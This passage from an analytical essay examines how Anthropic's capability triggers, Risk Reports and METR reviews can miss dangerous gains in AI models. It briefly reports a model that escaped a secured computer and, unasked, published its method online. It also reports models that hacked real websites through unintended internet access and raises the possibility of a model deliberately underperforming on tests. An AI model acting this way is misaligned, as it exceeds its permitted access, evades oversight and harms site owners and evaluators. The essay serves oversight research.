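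An external reviewer would see test results for every public model and might notice that Anthropic had underestimated one of them, but the extra analysis would have been due months earlier. Anthropic also doesn't have to wait for the reviewers to finish before it acts. Suppose the chief executive approves a report on 1 March and the board receives it on 3 March. The reviewers must get it by 10 March, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so the public may not see their comments until 9 April.

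The yearly review examines whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. If the company has decided that a model is not significantly more capable, no analysis was due, so a reviewer would find no missed step. A reviewer could ask whether anyone had made the comparison, but the policy doesn't require a record of it.

Employees are in the best position to object because they use the models. At least 200 of them see the unredacted Risk Report. They can complain anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer, and Anthropic promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates on these complaints, including unfounded ones. But "significantly" isn't defined by a number, so an employee who disagrees with a comparison would struggle to show that it broke a rule. The officer who may have made the comparison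 also has the authority to interpret the word. If a complaint concerns that officer's own conduct, at least one board member must receive it.

In November 2026, it became unclear when external review is compulsory. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold for automated AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

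Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research. But external review becomes compulsory only when a *model* crosses the threshold, and one of the two ways to meet that threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, which isn't a property of any one model. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could pass its own threshold without having a "highly capable" model, and so would not have to get an external review.

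### Model 2

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report that revealed two unreleased models, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2 was stronger, and staff used it heavily.

According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many tasks relevant to internal use", but said the gain was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* lists coding, agentic work and data generation among the uses. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these.

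Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes two measurements that give different impressions of the gain:

| Measure | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index | – | – | 1.5 points |
| Test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers | 54.8% | 50.3% | 62.8% |

Model 2's gain on the index looks small compared with Mythos Preview's 4.2-point lead over Opus 4.7, which was almost three times as large. Its gain on the research test is harder to dismiss, at 12.5 percentage points over Mythos 5 and 8 over Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't train it in a broad range of skills. If he is right, the index was a poor guide to Model 2's ability in AI research, which mattered most because a model that helps with that research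 can speed up the development of its successors.

The company wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in the assessments in earlier Risk Reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer showed improvements.

Two requirements with different baselines applied to Model 2. A Risk Report must include any internal model whose risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier Risk Report. The February report covered models only up to Opus 4.6. Model 2 was a large advance by comparison, so Anthropic had a strong reason to include it. Anthropic must produce a separate analysis within 30 days only if a model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. That baseline presumably included Mythos 5 because of its system card. Anthropic could therefore consistently conclude that Model 2 had to appear in the August report but didn't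 need its own analysis before then.

Outsiders could check that Anthropic had disclosed Model 2 and that its description of the model was consistent with the scores it published. They couldn't check the scores, because nobody outside the company could run the model. The evaluators at METR can run their own tests on released models, and Anthropic reported that METR's results on Mythos 5.1 agreed with the company's own finding on AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR later saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

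Outsiders also could not have known about Model 2 while it was new. The August report described Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, a month before publication, and staff may have been using Model 2 for some time before that. Brinsa considers the date when most employees gain access to a model one of the most useful facts in METR's later assessment. With these dates, METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Anyone who follows only public launches will miss a model that staff are already using to build the next one.

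### METR's review of the February report

The policy didn't require any of METR's reviews of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports, but Anthropic cooperated with them. In the first review, published on 8 May, METR (2026) examined the company's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of automating research and causing a catastrophe.

Anthropic's finding about the model's abilities depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the number of respondents, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

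If Anthropic had picked 16 employees at random and all had answered no, up to about 17% of the whole staff could still have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it wouldn't correct for people misjudging how useful AI is to them. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

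The argument had another gap. Anthropic asked whether the model could fully automate research, but AI could speed research up dangerously well before then.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed with the conclusion because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating such work.

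Anthropic planned to change its report in response, so METR published a second version of its review that accounted for the planned changes. Neither version covered Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. By the time the public could read an independent opinion of the February assessment, the assessment no longer applied to Anthropic's best model.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR later got much more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

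METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement was due to AI. Answering this takes the same measurements as a comparative trigger, because the rate of progress is the gap between models divided by the time between them. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

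| Estimate of the speed-up, from capability indices | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure.

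Including recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration either.

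METR also compared the public and private versions of the August Risk Report, both of which Brinsa quotes. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

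The public sentence fairly stated what Anthropic believed, but it left out how close the estimate was to the doubling that would meet the company's threshold. A finding that a new model is "not significantly more capable" can mislead in the same way, because readers get the same verdict whether the model barely changed or its estimated gain fell just short of whatever the company considers significant.

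METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in her own name, went further, saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress.

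Anthropic's policy would have required external review if the company had declared in August that its models had crossed the threshold and the report was significantly redacted. Anthropic therefore had something to gain from an estimate below 2. But METR was already working inside the company, with more access than the policy requires for such a review, so Anthropic was clearly not trying to avoid scrutiny of this question altogether.

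Readers of METR's findings face a similar problem to readers of the Risk Report. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern for a company worried about the pace of AI, but the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation.

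### The developer's interest and its knowledge

A developer that compares its own models has reasons to find only a small gain. If it does, it avoids writing an extra analysis, doesn't reveal how far ahead it is, and is less likely to face awkward questions just before a release.

Williams and Freund, who assessed version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy for the research organisation GovAI, concluded that its new transparency measures "still largely rely on self-reporting". Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so they described it as "grading its own homework". Anthropic said that no well-established organisations existed to carry out broader outside reviews. Williams and Freund replied that it could have helped to create some by promising to work with them. They still valued the Risk Reports, because no other leading developer explained its decisions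 to proceed in such a structured way. The trust gained the power to request a review after their assessment, but Mowshowitz notes that it didn't use that power for the August report.

The best argument for leaving the comparison to the developer is that it knows much more than anyone else. Only its staff can run an unreleased model and tell whether a low score came from a software bug. Anthropic has also published things that outsiders would probably never have discovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one of them, an eleven-month lapse disclosed in the August report. In the same report, Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February.

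These disclosures are evidence of good faith, but they can't show what the company left out. Mowshowitz found the report moderately reassuring, on the assumption that Anthropic had not silently omitted the worst. He also points out that the company doesn't always know what its models are doing. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. A developer has evidence that nobody else can see, but this helps only if the developer examines it, and Anthropic noticed what had happened only when events at OpenAI prompted it to go back through its records.

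Outside evaluators have conflicts of their own. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only powers that Anthropic can take back. The first complaint relies partly on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, but it acknowledges that AI companies, including Anthropic, give it access to their models and free use of them.

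Money is a more direct problem with another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, because Anthropic will pay it to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding a better arrangement.

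The terms for outside evaluators have become less restrictive. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers' conclusions didn't change, but they had seen only the internal Risk Report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

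Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced broader terms for future work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access like an employee's and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

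METR's findings in November partly answer Gyges's criticism from September, because social ties did not stop METR from contradicting the company on a threshold that mattered to it. The complaint about power is harder to answer, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't send those supervisors away. METR's access is not part of version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, so the company could end it without changing the policy.

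Gyges's point about staffing also applies to comparisons between models. METR needed eleven weeks to study one question, the pace of research, in depth, and in that time Anthropic published system cards for both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A team of six could check whether the company had reasonable grounds for a particular comparison, but it couldn't investigate every release that thoroughly.

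## How can a comparison miss a capability in a domain nobody compared?

Averaging scores across domains is enough to make a developer overlook the skill that matters, even when the comparison between two models is honest and outsiders observe it. Suppose a developer averages two scores, weighting coding at 0.8 and biology at 0.2. On the invented scale used earlier, 10 points correspond to a tenfold increase in effective compute.

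| | Weight | Gain | Gain in effective compute | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.8 | 2 points | 1.6-fold | 1.6 points |
| Biology | 0.2 | 20 points | 100-fold | 4.0 points |
| Weighted average | | 5.6 points | 3.6-fold | |

A fourfold trigger requires a gain of about 6 points, so this model doesn't get full testing even though its biology capability has improved a hundredfold. If coding hadn't improved, biology would have had to gain 30 points, or a thousandfold, to trigger full testing. In general, a domain with weight *w* has to improve by a factor of 4^(1/*w*) to reach the trigger when nothing else changes.

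The weighted combination of datasets that Anthropic planned in 2025 would have had this weakness, to a degree that depended on the weights. A capability index has no fixed weights, but a hundred coding benchmarks would still influence it more than five biology ones. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic acknowledges that its index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, and that another reasonable selection could emphasise or play down the model's strengths.

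A developer can avoid the problem by applying the trigger to the largest gain in any one domain instead of the average across domains, but only for domains in which it has a test.

### Do abilities rise together?

A general comparison covers an untested domain only on the assumption that a model's abilities rise together. Researchers check this assumption by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks and looking for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that explain the pattern in the scores. If the models that are good at law are also good at chemistry and programming, a single factor explains most of the differences between them.

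Early studies differed on whether models have one general ability or several. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a 2023 study of 29 models that found several distinct abilities. The largest, comprehension, explained only 33% of the variation that the tests had in common. A year later, Ilić and Gignac found that one general factor explained about two thirds of the variation in a much larger sample.

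More recent work has mostly found an even stronger general factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, started with 421 model configurations (one model at two reasoning settings counts as two) from a public leaderboard and based the main analysis on the 96 with scores on every test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used the same leaderboard. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used published scores for a much smaller set.

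| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the methods differ, and they also depend on which benchmarks are included. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for only about half of the variation.

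The rest is partly noise and partly real differences between models. Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant, but it was interpretable. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) also found that recent Claude models were relatively strong at software, though they may be catching up in mathematics.

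Zhu tested how well general ability predicts a benchmark score by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks based on paid professional work and tool use, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. A version with three factors explained 81%, so the scores contain some information that is lost in a single number. This advantage disappeared under some other statistical methods.

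New training methods may also weaken the correlation between abilities. Krakauer found that on four benchmarks, the first factor's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. The later figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence at most.

These studies provide little evidence about weapons-related capabilities. Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, following instructions and office-type work. None tests whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen or break into a network. A developer that uses the general factor to judge those abilities is applying it beyond the tests it was derived from.

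How risky that is depends on why abilities rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers work on each ability separately, and the abilities rise together only because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But in the contingent world, a developer that spent heavily on biology for one release could produce a jump in biology ability that barely changed the model's score on a general index. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world.

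### Why a high correlation doesn't limit one model's score

Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, but warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor.

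A developer usually compares models released a few months apart, and their abilities may be much less closely related. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is its general ability plus a strength or weakness specific to that test, which has a standard deviation of 7 points.

| Sample | Standard deviation of general ability | Correlation between the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models from several years | 20 points | 0.89 |
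| Models from one season | 5 points | 0.34 |

The correlation is the variance of general ability divided by the total variance, so it is 400/449 for the first row and 25/74 for the second. The second is lower because general ability varies less in the narrower sample. The tests and the way ability produces a score are the same in both.

Even in the wide sample, predictions for a single model are imprecise. When Zhu predicted hidden scores from the average of the others, the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. If hacking scores across all models had a standard deviation of 20 points and followed the same pattern, a model with a predicted score of 60 could easily score anywhere from 41 to 79. That range is much wider than the few-point gap a comparative trigger is supposed to detect.

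A correlation describes a tendency across many models, so one exception barely affects it. If 95 models follow the pattern and one is far better at biology than its general score would predict, the correlation stays high, even though the exception is the model that matters for safety.

### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, mainly because of its cyber abilities. The model looks like the obvious example of a missed capability, since the company's policy no longer covered hacking. Anthropic's researchers reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

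The jump looks larger on some tests than on others. Here are four comparisons with Opus 4.6, the strongest model in Anthropic's previous Risk Report. The simulated network attack comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known software flaws | 67% | 83% |
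| Simulated network attack: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Turning Firefox flaws into working attacks | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes |
| Taking full control of fully patched open-source programs | 0 | 10 |

Opus 4.6 already got halfway through the simulated attack, yet it almost never produced a working attack on Firefox. Smooth improvement in general skill can produce this pattern when a task has many steps that must all succeed. A model with a 70% chance of success at each of ten steps completes the task about 3% of the time, and raising that chance to 95% raises the completion rate to about 60%.

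Carlini and colleagues' explanation is consistent with that. They write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the case supports the assumption that abilities rise together, at least for hacking and programming. It also shows that a general measure can correctly indicate the direction of a change while revealing little about its practical effect.

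Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. General measures also showed an unusual jump. Taken at face value, the title *Over eight months of progress in two* would put the model at least six months ahead of the trend in general ability, close to the cyber figure. According to that analysis, however, Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the general score.

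The evidence is less clear about finding flaws than about exploiting them. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so part of the increase may come from more searching. In curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

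The comparative trigger did not miss Mythos Preview, because a general comparison was enough to flag it. In the system card, Anthropic judged the model "significantly more capable" than Opus 4.6, which required it to publish an analysis of the model's risks.

The policy did not cover hacking, so its trigger did not require Anthropic to test for it. The company could have complied fully and still released the model to everyone. Anthropic tested the model's cyber skills anyway, and it states in a footnote that its decision not to release the model generally did not stem from the policy. A company that did only what such a policy required might have known that the model was a large advance without learning how well it could hack a web browser.

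### Weak elicitation

A model can also have a dangerous skill that the tests fail to draw out. Suppose a new model is actually 8 points better than its baseline, which is above the fourfold threshold of about 6. If weak prompting or too little computing time lowers its score by 3 points, the measured gain is 5, and the developer decides the model doesn't need full safety testing. If the baseline's score were lowered by the same amount, the measured gain would still be 8. But testers have usually had months to learn how to get the best from the older model and only days or weeks with the new one.

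In practice, limited time and computing can cause testers to miss capabilities. The AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network. The model was still improving when it reached that limit, so its score is a lower bound. In the system card, Anthropic describes an outside evaluation of the model's AI research skills as severely constrained by time. The company also said it found oversights late in its own testing that had put it at risk of underestimating its models.

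Developers often test an unfinished version to save time. Epoch AI found that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. Some people who called the two models equal had relied on results from the early version. A screen run on that version would have understated the cyber ability of the model Anthropic deployed.

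The design of a test can also hide a skill. In Anthropic's Firefox evaluation, models chose among many flaws, two of which were especially useful. When testers removed those two, the smaller Sonnet 4.6 did better. Anthropic guesses that the model had recognised the best flaws and spent its effort on them but couldn't exploit them. Once they were gone, it explored others and had more success.

These problems can occur even when the model isn't holding anything back. A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly would create the same kind of error, and more prompting might not fix it.

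### Tests that are too easy

When a test is saturated, with models scoring close to the maximum, a strong model looks little better than a good one. Epoch AI blames this for part of the confusion over GPT-5.5, since many of the benchmarks first used for the comparison were saturated. Two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, later showed a large gap.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the flaws in CyberGym have descriptions too vague for a fair attempt, so it treats 95% as a perfect score, though it suspects even that is too high. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow a full attack in the test's normal setting. A tie at 65% on ExploitGym may therefore be as uninformative as a tie at 100% on another test.

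Finding flaws in source code is a dangerous skill, but Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for it when it wrote its assessment in June. Without one, developers have to look at real discoveries, as Carlini and colleagues did. A model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody knew about, but the number of flaws it finds also depends on how much money and time went into the search, so the count is hard to compare fairly with an older model's.

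### Changes in behaviour or safeguards

Some risks don't depend on a gain in capability, such as Opus 4.8's vulnerability to hijacking or the misbehaviour that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk. A comparison of abilities can't detect these risks, however many domains it includes.

A model can behave better than its predecessors and still pose more risk. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients may be in more danger than a novice's because the guide takes them to more dangerous places. People give a more capable model harder work, wider access and less supervision, so its rare mistakes can do more damage.

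In one incident, a tester asked an earlier version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. The model succeeded, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. A capability test would record the escape as a success, but someone would have to examine the model's other actions to notice the posting.

A developer therefore needs a separate set of triggers for these risks. A new training method, a weaker filter, a new tool or broader access could each trigger a fresh assessment, even if no score has changed. The European code's condition about known differences between models works this way.

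### A cheap test in every risk domain

The most direct remedy is to run at least one inexpensive test in each dangerous field. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad coverage because it helps protect against "surprising differential progress". The paper also recommends overlapping tests, so that one lucky or unlucky result doesn't decide the matter, and including some tests below the danger level, so that testers can see a model approaching it.

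Automated tests can be very short. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) used a model's answers to 16 questions to predict its scores on 112 tasks it hadn't taken, with an average error below 7 percentage points. By favouring questions that need little text, they cut the amount required for that accuracy from 141,000 tokens to 22,000.

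But this kind of saving doesn't help much with finding a capability in a domain nobody compared. The method picks questions that are informative about many tasks at once and estimates the other results from past correlations. This works well for general ability but poorly for finding a model that doesn't follow those correlations, so a developer has to test a model on biology to find an unusual strength there.

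A separate test with 100 questions would be enough for a rough check. If both models get about half the answers right, the gap between them has a margin of error of about 14 points. The test would therefore reveal the 20-point jump in the first example but not a 6-point gain. To reduce the margin to 6 points, the developer would need around 550 questions per domain, and writing good questions about weapons takes expert time. Tests of this kind also miss skills that appear only when people use the model, such as the improvement that Anthropic found in Opus 4.5 in its uplift trial.

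### Calendar limits and human judgment

A calendar limit, such as Anthropic's old six-month rule, requires a full assessment after a fixed period, whatever the comparison found. The developer doesn't have to predict which domain an unexpected capability will appear in, as long as the full assessment covers that domain. If such capabilities appear at random times, assessments every six months will find them after three months on average. The limit was more useful when a developer released two models a year. With a release every three weeks, eight or nine models could come out between full assessments.

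Shorter limits reduce the delay but bring back the rushed testing that Anthropic described under its three-month schedule. A developer could instead keep the long interval and run frequent checks only in the fields that change fastest.

Giving someone discretion to escalate takes almost no work until they use it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had this power under the 2025 policy. It is the only remedy here that lets someone act on a hint too vague for a rule. For example, Carlini and colleagues report that an engineer at Anthropic with no security training asked a model for an attack before going to bed and found a working one in the morning. The decision to hold back Mythos Preview was also discretionary.

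The weakness of discretion is that it depends on the person who has it. An officer under pressure to release may not look for reasons to delay, and may not hear about the engineer. Telling the officer what the training was meant to improve would help. Training a model on large amounts of biological data, for example, is a reason to test its biology capabilities before anyone sees a score.

### Full tests on a random sample

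A developer could estimate how often its screen fails by running full tests on a random sample of the models it cleared. None of the remedies above provides that estimate. In the earlier example, a screen cleared 15 of 20 models and missed one real advance. Fully testing three of the 15 at random would have required three extra assessments and given the developer a 20% chance of finding that miss.

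A 20% chance is poor protection against any one mistake. The sample is more useful as a check on the screen, because even one miss shows the developer that the rule needs to change. Even after ten random checks without a miss, the true miss rate among cleared models could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level, and after 30 it could be almost 10%. One company might need years to run 30 checks, and its models and tests would change in the meantime. Several developers using similar screens could learn faster by pooling their results.

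Exempt models have to be chosen for testing at random, because a developer that picks which ones to test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.1, can avoid those likely to produce unwelcome results.

### Twenty tests and one alarm

Testing every domain creates a new difficulty. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the new model is no better than the old one at anything, the probability of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. (Real tests overlap, which makes the figure lower, but the alarms then tend to come several at a time.)

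Staff would soon get used to explaining alarms away, and they would usually be right. Suppose one release in ten has a hidden jump in one domain, and the test for that domain catches it 80% of the time. Over ten releases, the developer would expect about ten false alarms and 0.8 real ones, so about one alarm in 13 would be real. The explanations staff gave for the false alarms would probably seem just as plausible for the real one. Anthropic's reasons for discounting Opus 4.8's two higher biology scores may well have been correct, but a developer whose alarms are mostly false needs a way to check whether such reasons are sound or just convenient.

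It could make each test stricter, cutting the false-alarm rate per test from 5% to 0.25%. The chance of at least one false alarm across all the tests would then fall from 64% to about 5%. But each stricter test would have only a 37% chance of catching a jump that the original test would have caught 80% of the time.

The developer does better to keep the 5% level and, whenever a test raises an alarm, run a second test with fresh questions on the same skill.

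| Rule | Chance of any false alarm | Chance of catching the jump |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 64% | 80% |
| One test at 0.25% | 5% | 37% |
| A test at 5%, then a fresh one at 5% | 5% | 64% |

This adds about one test per release on average. If the second test also raises an alarm, the developer assesses that domain fully. The developer should commit to this rule before seeing any scores. Writing a second set of questions for all 20 domains takes more work, but the developer can reuse the set until a model trains on it or the questions become too easy.

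A fresh test corrects for bad luck but not for a mistake in scoring the answers. If an automated grader rejects a sound method, as Anthropic believes happened to Mythos Preview in the DNA-screening test, it may reject the same method again. To correct this, someone has to read the answers and publish a new score.
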